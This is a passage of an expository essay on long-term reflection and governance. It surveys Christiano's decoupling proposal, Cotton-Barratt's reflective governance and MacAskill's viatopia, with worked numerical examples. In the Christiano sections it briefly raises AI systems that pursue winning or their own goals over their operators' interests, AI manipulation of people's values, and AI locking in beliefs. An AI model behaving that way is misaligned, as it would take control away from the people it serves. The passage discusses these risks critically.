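Separate communities can make more discoveries than a single one. If each of twenty communities had an independent 5% chance of finding a much better way to live, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 64%. If they had all copied the same model from the start, that chance would be only 5%. But a success in one community helps the others only if they hear about it. If they never do, each person's chance of living in the better way is still 5%.

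Nozick relies on people's memories and records to spread the results of communities' experiments, and expects people who hold back at first to join the ones that turn out well. He opposes compulsory information programmes for adults who want to join a community, so his framework depends on their curiosity. The Archipelago spreads information less well, because Alexander lets each community shut out whatever it dislikes. The communities whose customs most need criticism would have the strongest reason to do so. Their children would hear about the alternatives from the UniGov teacher, but adults who wanted to reform their own community might never learn that another had already solved the same problem. His internet subcultures have a similar weakness, because people can limit themselves to sources that share their values, a feature he likes.

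A defender could change the rule so that a community may refuse broadcasts but may not punish a member who asks for information. UniGov could also publish a record, open to anyone, of what each community had tried and what had happened. Adults could then keep unwanted messages out of their homes without deciding what their neighbours may know.

None of this would work as well if the communities settled different star systems. Aldred looked for writing on how an institution could govern members living light years apart and found nothing very relevant. The closest thing on the list is "Succession", a story by Richard Ngo.

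## Christiano's proposal to separate deliberation from competition

Communities that never invade one another can still compete. If one spends a century debating how to live while its neighbours build factories and buy land, it may reach wise conclusions but have no influence left to act on them. Its members might foresee this and stop debating.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, addressed this problem in a 2021 essay. He proposed decoupling, which means making the outcome of deliberation independent of who wins economic or military competition.

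### Alice and Bob

Christiano explains the idea through two characters, Alice and Bob, who could stand for two people or two countries. They disagree about the future, and neither is yet sure what to want from it. Deliberation is whatever helps them find out, including thinking, learning about the world, talking to each other, settling disagreements and looking for better ways to do all of this. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars.

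Deliberation and competition both change the people who take part. Competition shapes them into people who can win conflicts. It rewards those who hand decisions to the first AI system available, and it favours ideas that spread easily, whether or not there is good reason to believe them. Deliberation lets people become what they would like to be and delegate to an AI only once they trust its judgment more than their own. Christiano expects competition to speed up as AI systems take it over, and he fears that it will lead to a future nobody wanted.

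Alice and Bob could pause the competition until they have finished thinking, but they would need more than a peace treaty. If their economies started out equal, and Alice's grew by 2% a year while Bob's grew by 3%, Bob's would be almost twice as large after seventy years, and he could win the war they had postponed. Alice would therefore want the pause to cover any economic development that might give either of them an advantage later, which could be most economic development. Somebody would have to inspect their factories and laboratories while they deliberated, much as in the world Hanson expects. Christiano does not rule out a pause, but he considers it uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap.

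Decoupling lets the rivalry continue while Alice and Bob think at their own pace. Each has AI systems that earn money for them, keep them safe and, if necessary, fight for them. When Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gathered. Eventually her own efforts would add so little that she would lose nothing by leaving the competition to her AI. A pause is the special case of decoupling in which deliberation finishes before competition begins.

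People can separate deliberation from competition a little without AI. For example, a family can make its fortune first and leave its grandchildren to decide what the money is for. But making the fortune will change the family, and that will affect what the grandchildren decide.

In a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano described a more practical version of the proposal. An ordinary person might own shares in an index fund while AI systems ran the companies and competed with one another. He admitted that a world with so much war and rivalry was not the best imaginable, but it seemed to him the best feasible one. Engineers may build powerful AI within years, whereas people would naturally take generations to decide what, if anything, should succeed humanity. He wanted technology that does not force this decision early, and thought developers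 should not build AI if they can't avoid forcing it.

Christiano's version of the long reflection takes place during rapid change. In the essay, he expected explosive economic growth within 50 to 100 years, or much sooner, but pictured many people still living recognizable lives, raising children, arguing about philosophy and altering themselves cautiously. He thought this slowly changing community would determine humanity's future, however strangely the AI systems around it behaved.

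### What the AI systems have to do

The plan requires AI systems that try to do what their operators want. If Alice's AI puts winning ahead of her interests, she loses out even if it beats its competitors, and whatever goals the most capable systems happen to have will determine the future.

Her AI must also be about as good at competing as anyone else's. Christiano relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an AI with alien goals could do to gain influence, an AI working for a person could do on that person's behalf. If this is true, everyone keeps roughly the share of influence they started with. Wei Dai, who wrote *The Long (Self-)Correction*, doubted it in an earlier discussion, because an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans without them. Christiano answered that Alice would not order her AI to start a car company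 just because she had heard that those were profitable. She would ask it for influence she could later use for any purpose, and for continued control over the proceeds. That answer deals with bad business ideas, but it does not protect a person who gives everything to an untrustworthy AI because doing so seemed wise at the time, a danger that also worries Christiano.

In late 2026, AI agents can do a lot of delegated work, but they aren't reliable enough for anyone to trust an agent with their own safety for decades. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from ShellBench, a test of everyday chores such as reconciling expenses. The best of twelve models finished 62.5% of the tasks, and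 15.7% of all attempts failed a safety check.

Unequal delegates would be a problem even if they were all loyal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over the belongings of 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In two of the four parallel markets, the company randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. People rated the deals equally fair whichever model represented them.

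A small edge of this kind could grow over a long deliberation. If Alice and Bob began with equal wealth, and her AI earned 6% a year while his earned 5%, she would own about 72% of the total after a century. Bob could still deliberate freely, but his conclusions would have much less influence.

One commenter on the essay objected that competition keeps creating unforeseen situations in which Alice may not know what she wants and her AI cannot infer it. Suppose Bob's AI offers mining rights on an asteroid in exchange for permission to warm an ocean. Alice's AI can estimate the profit, but the right answer also depends on how much she cares about whales. If she has never thought about this, she must do so by the negotiation's deadline, which is the kind of pressure decoupling was supposed to spare her. She could tell her AI to refuse any offer that raises such a question, but rivals with fewer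 scruples would then gain on her.

The delegates might also deserve moral consideration themselves. Christiano told Patel there was a significant chance that people would eventually build AI systems that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat, and that nobody had a good idea when. Alice's time to reflect would then depend on the labour of beings who could not own property or refuse to work. Christiano thought that companies in such a world should not be building AI systems as tools to make money. Decoupling would then lose the workforce it depends on, unless engineers could build delegates that could run a company or a war without having interests of their own.

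### Persuasion

Alice and Bob can't deliberate entirely alone, because much of deliberation is talking to other people. Bob knows things that Alice doesn't, and he may have the best arguments for a view she has never taken seriously. But each conversation also lets him compete with her by choosing which facts to mention, misleading her or playing on her fears. If her AI does whatever she wants, then changing what she wants may be an easier way to capture her resources than defeating her in a war.

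This would bring back the race that decoupling was meant to end. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to become smarter quickly, either to manipulate the other or to resist manipulation. Even if Alice would have preferred to change slowly, she might have to hand her judgment to an AI she doesn't trust because Bob has already done so.

Christiano sees no clean solution. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. They might still trade, but they could not really learn from each other. They might also be unable to reconvene, because either could have decided while apart to treat the other as an enemy, and the other would find this hard to check. Christiano suggests that they could share details of their histories or join new, purpose-built communities whose origins both sides trusted, though he calls such approaches exotic.

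The same fear could divide a whole society. Another commenter imagined persuasion so powerful that small groups whose members trusted one another could still think well, but outsiders would be afraid to listen to their conclusions. This would be especially damaging to distributed reflection. In Alexander's Archipelago, communities shut out their neighbours' ideas because they dislike them, and a reformer can at least urge them to be more curious, but refusing to listen would be sensible if the ideas might be designed to manipulate them.

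Alice and Bob could instead agree not to race ahead and not to manipulate each other. Christiano thinks they may need to do this early, before somebody manipulates the agreement itself. But they would have to define manipulation. A rule against false statements would miss someone who misleads by selecting true ones, and a rule against emotional appeals would silence most campaigners against cruelty. Christiano told Patel that manipulation was the messy case he thought about most. A ban on asking an AI how to murder a million people restricts hardly anyone, but a rule about persuasion would affect things many people legitimately want to do.

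### Agreeing before anyone has won

Part of deliberation is negotiation, and what people will accept depends on how powerful they are. Alice and Bob might prefer to promise each other respectful treatment while neither knows who will end up more powerful. But they talk at human speed while their AI systems compete as fast as possible, so the outcome of the competition may be clear before they have agreed on anything.

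Suppose Alice and a rival each have an even chance of winning control of 100 units of resources, and each values resources at their square root, so that the first units matter most. Without an agreement, each can expect 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree beforehand that the winner will leave the loser 20 units, each can expect 0.5 × (√80 + √20), or about 6.7, so both should sign. If they wait until Alice knows she has won, she has no selfish reason to sign, because keeping everything is worth 10 to her and keeping 80 units is worth only about 8.9.

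If the parties rushed to write a detailed treaty, it might take them far from the process they would have chosen. Christiano therefore suggests promising very little at first. They could agree to avoid learning who is ahead until they have a better agreement. Or they could agree that, long after the contest, the winner will divide the resources according to a careful prediction of what they would have settled on if they had never seen the result.

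In his strangest suggestion, Alice would win and then simulate Bob as he would have been if he had won. With enough care, she could make herself unable to tell whether she was the real winner or part of a simulation Bob was running to decide how generously to treat her. The two could then negotiate without knowing who held the power. Christiano calls these ideas weird, and he worries less about this problem than about persuasion. The ideas all depend on the winner keeping her word when nobody can force her to, although a winner whose AI had bound itself in advance might have no choice.

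### Who would lose by it

Christiano expects any form of decoupling to benefit some people at the expense of others. Limits on advertising would hurt people with money to spend on it, and limits on shouting matches would hurt those whose positions sound best when shouted. Some people mainly want something from Earth, whatever it is, to spread through the universe, and they do better when competition shapes values. All of these people have a reason to use their advantages to prevent decoupling while they still can. A pause would have opponents too, since people who had invested in armies and AI systems would get less value from them. People who agreed that competition was dangerous could therefore fight over which remedy to adopt.

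The poor could also object that the proposal preserves inequalities of influence. If strategy-stealing works, a family that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth will have about a millionth of the influence when it finishes deliberating. Christiano's model case includes secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone, so the family would live comfortably. But it would have almost no say over the distant future, even though its conclusions might be as good as anyone's. MacAskill's idea of giving each living person an equal share of the universe would remove this unfairness, though the wealthy would have to agree to it.

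### Competition as a check on thought

Christiano is also uneasy about what would happen if decoupling succeeded. Under ideal decoupling, the resources people end up with would not depend on how they deliberate. He gives three examples. Alice may not care what happens to her resources and may never think about it. Bob's community may reason so poorly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions. Charlie is careless, and over a long enough period he is bound to build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Ordinarily all three would lose influence to more careful people, but with decoupling they would keep it and might spend enormous resources on projects that nobody really likes.

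This resembles Larks's argument that practical failure keeps thinking in contact with reality, though Christiano still favours decoupling on balance. He regards competition as neither a reliable safeguard nor the best one. A careful community could imitate it by identifying choices that would make it lose in the open world and asking whether it still endorsed them. A monastery, for example, might decide that keeping its vows was worth having no children. But Christiano suspects that most people are not so careful and would benefit from some outside pressure to keep them honest.

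He therefore suggests allowing competition in areas where it is safe. States could compete to be great places to live instead of fighting wars. A government that misunderstood medicine or housing would lose residents to one that understood them, so it could learn of its mistake without a war.

How well this works depends on what the competitors can lose. If people who moved took their share of influence with them, a badly run state would become weaker, so its leaders would have a strong reason to think clearly. But influence would then depend on competition again, and states would have a reason to manipulate potential migrants. If only pride were at stake, the pressure to think clearly would be mild. The competition also wouldn't test every kind of belief. Few people would leave a state with excellent schools because it had absurd plans for what to do with distant galaxies in a million years.

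Christiano also suggests imposing temporary paternalistic restrictions and relaxing them once people have shown a reasonably high level of competence. This is the least liberal part of the essay. Somebody would have to decide what counts as competence, and the people restricted might include everyone who disagreed with that decision.

### The exchange with Wei Dai

In the comments, Dai asked whether deliberation had come this far only because of competition. Present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or catch up with richer countries. Without such pressure, Dai suggested, societies might slip back or drift at random, and nobody knows how to prevent this. Dai expected bad deliberation to destroy a very large part of the future's potential value, easily more than half, because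 some people would never recover from a bad idea and others would have their AI systems lock one in.

Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether competition weeds out a few people who go wrong or keeps nearly everyone from going wrong. He did not see much evidence of widespread, permanent backsliding. He considered whether Communist China had changed course only because it failed to solve basic material problems, but he found little support for that idea. Violence and insecure property seemed to play an essential part in many cases of serious decline, and decoupling is supposed to protect people from both.

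Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through easy mistakes, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10% through hard ones. Competitive discipline might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second. On these figures, giving up that discipline would lose about five percentage points, so decoupling is worthwhile if uncontrolled competition would lose more than that by distorting people's values. Dai's estimate could support the opposite conclusion. If bad deliberation would destroy 60% of the value and competition could prevent a third of that loss, giving up competitive discipline would lose twenty points.

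Dai replied that nobody could have direct evidence of permanent decline, since nobody can see the far future, but that the current decline was severe. Dai's examples came from both sides of American politics: local policy debates in which people weighed arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and close acquaintances who could not be talked out of believing that the 2020 election was stolen. Dai suggested that standards of reasoning may drift as fashions do, because people use beliefs, like clothes, partly to signal something about themselves. New technologies such as cable news and social media can also disrupt these standards without anyone intending it. In the past, groups that happened to adopt effective standards outcompeted the rest, and Dai could not see what would correct the drift once that competition stopped.

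Christiano and Dai still disagree about whether people recover from the bad ideas they talk themselves into. Christiano's figures imply that almost everyone eventually does, and Dai asked what mechanism would make this happen. History can't settle the question, because no large society has lived for long without rivals. The lack of permanent backsliding in the past is only mildly reassuring, since no past society had AI systems that could hold its descendants to its beliefs.

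Christiano and Dai are closer on that danger than one would expect from their numbers. Christiano thought the easy losses would come mainly from the ability to lock in a poor view, which he counted among his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He also thought bad deliberation was about as important a problem as AI alignment but received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment. Dai wanted many more people to study how groups could define manipulation and enforce agreements against it. If they succeeded, humanity might avoid the worst losses without first discovering the correct way to do philosophy, a breakthrough that Dai later argued viatopia would need.

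### The restrictions that remain

Christiano would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible. Suppose a sect orders its AI to follow the sect's current scripture forever, even if the members later change their minds. Nozick, who accepted voluntary slavery, might have to allow this. Christiano's restriction would protect the members' future selves and their children, but it would also overrule a choice the members made freely. Christiano thought a global democracy could also commit itself to a mistake, so he did not see dictatorship as the main problem.

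Other restrictions concern weapons. Christiano told Patel that governments should control technologies that make destruction easier than defence. If people became rich enough to own factories that could build a thousand tanks, the law would have to forbid it. Governments might also limit what people could ask an AI to do. The rules would eventually have to be international. Countries could agree on them one danger at a time or adopt broad rules for AI. He thought such a regime might last a very long time but not forever. In the very long run he expected something like a strong world government, mainly because war is so costly.

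The table compares the two arrangements.

| Act | If Alice and Bob pause | If they decouple |
|---|---|---|
| Building factories for profit | Forbidden if it could give either an advantage later | Allowed, apart from factories for dangerous weapons |
| Fighting a war | Forbidden | Possible, with treaties against the most destructive weapons |
| Flooding the other side with AI-written propaganda | Forbidden | Allowed unless they have agreed that it counts as manipulation |
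| Ordering an AI to follow one creed forever | Allowed unless they add a rule | Possibly forbidden |
| Racing to claim other stars | Forbidden | Probably delayed by a separate agreement |

The charge of central planning mostly doesn't apply to decoupling. Nobody decides how Alice and Bob should live, how long they should think or what they should conclude, and the economy can grow. Decoupling also imposes no final answer on them, though the side with more resources will put more of its own answer into effect. The charge of coercion is harder to answer, because decoupling still needs rules about weapons, manipulation and irrevocable commitments, even though it needs far less policing than a pause. It also allows wars, in which AI systems might do the fighting and people could still die.

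Space settlement revives the case for a delay, the restriction that defenders of the long reflection most often want. One commenter pointed out that efficient competitors would send ships as fast as possible to claim resources first, and that some ships would travel too far apart ever to communicate again. Christiano estimated that each year of waiting would lose about a billionth of the future's value. He expected strong global coordination before anyone settled other stars, but was not sure it would delay settlement long enough for biological humans to finish deliberating. His best guess, which he did not think very likely, was that people would reach their conclusions at different times over years or decades, under earlier agreements that kept slow thinkers from falling far behind. Those agreements would have to be made quickly, so Alice and Bob's AI systems might have to negotiate them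 before either of them knew what to ask for.

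## Reflection without a final stage: good reflective governance and viatopia

Alice and Bob would eventually finish deliberating, tell their AI systems what they wanted and live with the result. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who used to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that humanity's reflection has to finish this way. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that people aim for good reflective governance, meaning decision-making good enough to keep improving itself and eventually reach a great future.

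### Planning in a fog

Cotton-Barratt compares the future to a landscape covered in fog. People can prepare for specific events up to what he calls the planning horizon, which is usually less than twenty years away. Past that point they can act only in broad ways, and past the foresight horizon they usually cannot meaningfully predict the effects of their actions. He finds it hard to reason about anything more than a thousand years ahead, and thinks the limit may be much closer, especially if technological change accelerates.

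Most attempts to improve the distant future will therefore have no predictable effect on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a school reform makes voters 10 percentage points more likely to choose wise leaders, and that half of the effect disappears with each generation. After ten generations, only about 0.01 percentage points would remain.

The exceptions are conditions that last once a society has entered them. Cotton-Barratt borrows the term "basin of attraction" from dynamical systems, where it means a region from which a system always moves towards the same state, as a marble placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Extinction is the clearest case, since nobody recovers from it. He thinks good governance could also last, because people who decide well will want their successors to decide at least as well and to avoid major traps.

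He also expects that any truly great future would come from a process that keeps producing good decisions. He therefore treats survival as necessary but not sufficient, and says humanity should aim both to avoid existential catastrophe and to reach good reflective governance before the foresight horizon.

### No separate phase and no blueprint

This idea is close to the long reflection, since both assume that a great future will take a lot of thought. Cotton-Barratt avoids the older term because reflection may never be a distinct phase. It could continue into the far future as new questions came up, some of them local. For example, if settlers on a distant moon found microbes, they could work out for themselves what they owed the microbes, and nobody on Earth would have to settle the question centuries beforehand.

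This meets the complaint about an imposed answer more directly than Ord's version, because there would be no point at which philosophers finished and everyone else had to comply. But it also removes the point at which humanity would check whether it was ready to launch probes to other stars. Somebody would still have to prevent a launch in the meantime, and Cotton-Barratt is lukewarm about safeguards meant to last forever. He suspects most stable conditions other than good reflective governance would stop later generations from thinking matters through. A commitment that only ruled out certain risks might avoid this, but he guesses it would usually be no better than ordinary work to reduce those risks in the nearer future.

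He advises against committing to any particular design yet, because other kinds of governance could also last. A powerful AI that wanted only paperclips might reflect carefully on how to make more of them. A dictatorship might reflect for centuries and still miss what was valuable. Either could be as hard to leave as the state he hopes for, and founders who misunderstood what good governance requires might create one by accident.

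Cotton-Barratt worries more about omitting something from the original arrangement than about including too much, since a good process can discard what it does not need. Later generations could drop pointless ceremonies required by a founding charter, but they might never consider animals if the charter gave nobody a reason to. He also thinks, however, that some ingredients could distort the process. For example, a duty to defer to the founders would affect how people judged every proposal to change the charter, including a proposal to abolish the duty.

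For now, he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation, sincerity and moral action, develop tools that help with these, and study what good reflective governance would involve. None of this is coercive. But his definition depends on where a government leads, so a wise autocrat who reliably steered humanity to a great future would meet it. A liberal therefore needs a further reason to expect that autocrats will not be wise.

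### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill has also moved away from a single long phase. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that survival is only a small part of what is at stake. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. These figures, which are close to his own views, make the future worth 8% of the best feasible one in expectation. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, but ensuring that any surviving civilization did as well as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

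On these figures, existential security would leave humanity with a tenth of what it could have. MacAskill thinks humanity should aim instead for viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future. The word means "by way of this place". He compares viatopia to high ground that lost travellers climb to see where to go.

MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which designs an ideal society and aims straight for it, usually producing designs that later generations found repellent. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, without any larger view of where society should go, which the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism and Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He sees much to recommend in this approach, but doubts that people could use it to decide which problems to put first if AI far more capable than any human caused many huge ones at once.

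A commenter named Simon asked for a case in which piecemeal engineers and viatopians would act differently. An 80,000 Hours interview with MacAskill, recorded a month later, contains a good one. MacAskill suggested that governments agree to ban settlement outside the solar system before 2100, arguing that nobody yet knows how to govern space or divide it up. Interstellar settlement harms no one today, so a government that dealt only with urgent problems would ignore it. MacAskill calls such an arrangement "lock-out" because it entrenches a process to keep the outcome open, as the United States Constitution does at its best.

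A ban with an end date requires much less restraint than a reflection lasting ten thousand years, and it reduces the danger that Hanson sees in a reflection people have no way to end. If people are no readier in 2100, they could agree to another delay. *Why Viatopia is Important* mentions MacAskill's earlier proposal, "bootstrapping to viatopia", in which society would progressively put off its major decisions.

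The long reflection is now only one form that viatopia could take, and MacAskill no longer requires it to be long, because AI might shorten the work.

But AI would speed up only some of the work. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined the past century's technology arriving within ten years, while people and institutions worked at their usual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted little more than a day, and he cited Robert Kennedy's remark that with less time the American side would probably have acted more aggressively. He also said that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years, however clever the researchers were. Tests of his charter cities could not be rushed either, because nobody can learn how a new kind of community treats the people born into it until those people have grown up.

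### Which societies would qualify

In a footnote to the January 2026 essay on Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so better outcomes with less than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening do not raise the standard. The definition uses the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

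Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100, and a society has a 55% chance of a future worth 90, a 35% chance of one worth 5 and a 10% chance of one worth nothing. Its expected value is 49.5 + 1.75 + 0 = 51.25, so it qualifies. If the worst future were worth −50 instead, perhaps because it contained vast suffering, the expected value would fall to 46.25 and the society would not qualify.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can measure value on such a scale. MacAskill offers them a different test, which requires the society to have a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. In *Better Futures*, near-best means at least 90% as good as the best feasible future. The table applies both tests to five societies.

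| What may happen | Expected value | Passes the 50% test | Passes the alternative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% chance of 90, 35% of 5, 10% of 0 | 51.25 | Yes | No |
| 55% chance of 90, 35% of 5, 10% of −50 | 46.25 | No | No |
| 51% chance of 100, 49% of extinction, worth 0 | 51 | Yes | No |
| 60 for certain | 60 | Yes | No |
| 95% chance of 95, 5% of 0 | 90.25 | Yes | Yes |

The society that might end at −50 could qualify by making that future less likely. If it replaced most of that risk with futures worth 5, it would pass once the chance of the terrible outcome was below about 3%. The test is therefore sensitive to small chances of disaster, provided the disaster is worse than nothing. It is much less sensitive to the risk of extinction. A society with a 49% chance of dying out passes, though few people would describe it as on track. A society that is certain to end at 60, with no chance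 of a near-best future, also passes. The alternative test excludes both societies and is closer to what the word "viatopia" suggests.

By the figures in *Better Futures*, the present world scores 8, so even the looser test asks for a sixfold improvement.

MacAskill counts the whole history of a society as its outcome, which lets liberals include their concerns. Someone who thinks that no future imposed by a dictator is near-best can give every such history a low value, however happy its people are, while someone who disagrees can give the same history a value of 95. Whether the definition protects liberty therefore depends on who assigns the values.

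### What a viatopia would contain

MacAskill gives a provisional list of societal primary goods rather than a blueprint. He extends to societies an idea from Rawls, who described primary goods, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth, as things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's list includes material abundance, scientific and technological capability, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to gain from trade, and enough coordination to avoid war and other wasteful competition.

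A rich and peaceful society could still drift, so he adds conditions that would help it choose its direction. The society should keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. Its public debate should let better arguments win over time, and its decision-making should help people achieve what they value as fully as possible. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

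Not everyone wants everything on the list. The Amish could pursue their ideal with much less technology than their neighbours have, and they might find it easier if the rest of the world had less too. Technological capability is useful for most aims, but it also increases the power of some communities over others. Demanding stability has a drawback too, because a structure that protects open debate from its enemies also protects its designers' mistakes. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, pointed out that MacAskill has to hope that processes are easy to lock in and outcomes are hard to, and MacAskill agreed that there was a tension.

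Wiblin also asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous, since people should obviously pass through a good intermediate state on the way to a good final one. MacAskill replied that he intended it as a framework for organising thought, but that it was not trivial, given how many thinkers have argued for utopias. The list has some content, because it ranks a pleasant world that cannot change course below a poorer one that still can. It offers much less guidance on what to do when the conditions conflict, for instance when letting people have what they value now would close off futures they might come to prefer.

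MacAskill described the essay as the first in a series that would later discuss what viatopia might look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists papers from the following months related to this subject, including ones on world government, a global convention to govern rapid AI progress, and paying for goods that people value for moral reasons.

### Whether reflection should ever finish

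One reader of the newsletter proposed "Viatopia all the way down". The reader thought that society should only ever answer the question of how to live provisionally, even after eons. Otherwise, it might leave viatopia for a seemingly magnificent vision that its members were too limited to recognise as a narrow dead end.

Jordan Arel pursues the opposite ideal in *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025). Arel's "Deep Reflection" is a comprehensive examination of everything that bears on the best achievable future, and it ends with a strategy for reaching that future. Viatopia would be a means of getting there. Arel names two obstacles: getting people to agree to reflect before making large changes that are hard to reverse, and then getting them to act on the resulting strategy.

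The second obstacle is the one in Goldstein and Salib's example of an AI that finishes the reflection in an hour but persuades hardly anyone. Arel hopes to avoid it by making people so comfortable that they raise few objections, while institutions "gently encourage" them to become wiser and security measures block the most dangerous paths. Arel observes that most people are content once their main needs are met. This may well be true, but a liberal will ask who designed the encouragement and whether a contented population could still refuse the strategy.

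Arel contrasts this with Cotton-Barratt's ongoing process, in which people would reflect carefully at each step, and acknowledges that the ongoing process might be better.

A civilization can do well without reaching a final answer. Suppose, for example, that acting now would achieve 50% of the possible value, that each century of reflection closes half of the remaining gap, and that each century of delay loses 1% of whatever the civilization would otherwise achieve. It would then do best by acting after five centuries, achieving about 93.6%. Its moral knowledge would still be incomplete, but another century of reflection would lose more value through delay than it added. Acting at any point between three and ten centuries from now would achieve at least 90%, which counts as near-best.

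The newsletter reader could accept this, because people can act on an answer while continuing to doubt it. Irreversible acts are harder to reconcile with continued doubt. Launching self-replicating probes on a provisional answer makes that answer final in practice for the places the probes reach, but forbidding the launch means giving up most of the universe for as long as people remain unsure. Cotton-Barratt's approach, like Ord's rule, lets people act on what they are confident about and go on discussing the rest, which makes this dilemma less frequent but cannot eliminate it.

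### Can anyone describe a waystation?

David Mathers, commenting on Forethought's essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Changing the target helps only if they are better at it. MacAskill had admitted in the March 2025 interview that, although he is a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society containing trillions of AI systems would look like.

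MacAskill answers that people can often recognise a good waystation without knowing the destination. For example, a teenager with no career in mind still knows that an education will help. This comparison supports him less than it seems to, because people know this from having watched millions of earlier teenagers, and nobody has watched a civilization go through the arrival of superintelligence. His case is stronger for some items on his list than for others, since there is plenty of evidence that war and censorship make it harder to correct mistakes, but very little about which collective procedures would lead to good decisions over thousands of years.

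Cotton-Barratt is closer to Mathers than to MacAskill. He thinks nobody can yet specify a state that would certainly count as good reflective governance, and that actively planning to reach one would be a mistake. MacAskill wants a conception specific enough to guide decisions during the arrival of superintelligence, which he believes is already beginning. If MacAskill is right about the timing, people may have to make these decisions before they understand them, and a rough list would be better than none.

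Another commenter, Tristan Katz, objected to offering a positive vision at all. He argued that if the transition is as dangerous as MacAskill says, the priority is to delay it until it is safe, and anyone who describes a good outcome should add that people ought to try to avoid the process that leads there. MacAskill partly agrees. He told Wiblin that he favours slowing AI down at the point where it speeds up AI research itself, but he opposed a pause on training new models in early 2026 because less careful developers would use it to catch up.

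### Better arguments

Dai's objection concerns the condition that better arguments should win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and Dai doubts that most people can reflect well on their values, even with AI's help. A solution would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) so convincing that everyone accepted it.

Dai also repeats that people use their beliefs partly as signals. Anyone who admits to doing this with moral values looks bad, so hardly anyone discusses it openly, and a philosophical breakthrough might not change that.

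Viatopia probably doesn't need universal agreement. Courts reach verdicts without a settled theory of evidence, and people who distrust one another's reasoning can still agree on rules such as publishing the arguments on both sides. But courts can discover some of their mistakes, for example when a new test clears a convicted prisoner. A society that adopted a bad moral argument might never get comparable evidence of its mistake. Designers would also have to build a forum that favoured "better" arguments before agreeing on what made an argument better. They could choose conditions that seem helpful on almost any view, such as freedom to criticise and time to reply, but these would not guarantee that the best argument prevailed.

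A newsletter reader made a cruder version of the complaint, asking who "we" referred to in MacAskill's essay. The reader thought most people were unwilling or unable to have the discussion, and said the hope for a useful consensus was itself utopian.

### Who holds power

Mathers also noticed that the essay did not mention concentration of power or wealth. This is a large omission, because five of the best conditions on the list would be worth little if one person could cancel them.

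MacAskill discusses the distribution of power elsewhere. *Better Futures* lists preventing autocracy as one way to keep options open. Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, is a summary of an interview with him, with extracts. Its questions about viatopia begin with how widely power is distributed and who has it, including AI systems and future generations. In the interview, MacAskill called himself "very pro distribution of power", but acknowledged the counterargument that if many groups could each destroy the world, humanity might be safer with only one powerful group in charge.

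His reply gives liberals the reason that Cotton-Barratt's definition lacks. Any single ruler probably has the wrong moral view and might keep it even after reflecting. People who reach absolute power are also worse than average, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were. And a ruler without equals stops hearing objections, which are a large part of why people reconsider their values.

The same concern is behind MacAskill's proposal for an international project to build superintelligence, which he defends mainly as better than a project run by the United States alone. Suppose each of five democracies had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition. If those chances were independent, there would be about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all five became authoritarian, but about a two-thirds chance that at least one did. The chances would not be independent if the same technology helped would-be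 autocrats everywhere. MacAskill also hopes the countries would write rules that stop their AI from helping anyone seize power.

Wiblin said some people had called the plan dystopian, because the coalition would have to stop its competitors to stay ahead. MacAskill agreed this was a huge tension, and he was unsure whether such a project would be better than leaving development to regulated private companies. A coalition strong enough to keep everyone else from building superintelligence would be at least as powerful as the enforcing bodies that critics of the long reflection fear.

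### Markets as a route

Simon thought people might not need new institutions. Markets could be the best path to viatopia because they don't require anyone to define the best future in advance. Governments would tax activities that harm third parties and prevent any company from monopolising superintelligence. Based on the theorems of welfare economics, he thought markets would then maximise social welfare. This would be the most decentralized version of viatopia and would answer the complaint about central planning.

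Ord, who says he loves markets, replied that the theorems do not show this. Under the first theorem, a market without failures reaches a point at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that point can still be terrible. Suppose Ann has 99 units of food and Ben has 1, and each person's welfare is the square root of the number of units they have. No trade can help Ben without hurting Ann, so the allocation is efficient, but total welfare is only about 10.9, compared with about 14.1 if they had 50 units each. A world in which billions stay as poor as they are now could be efficient in the same sense.

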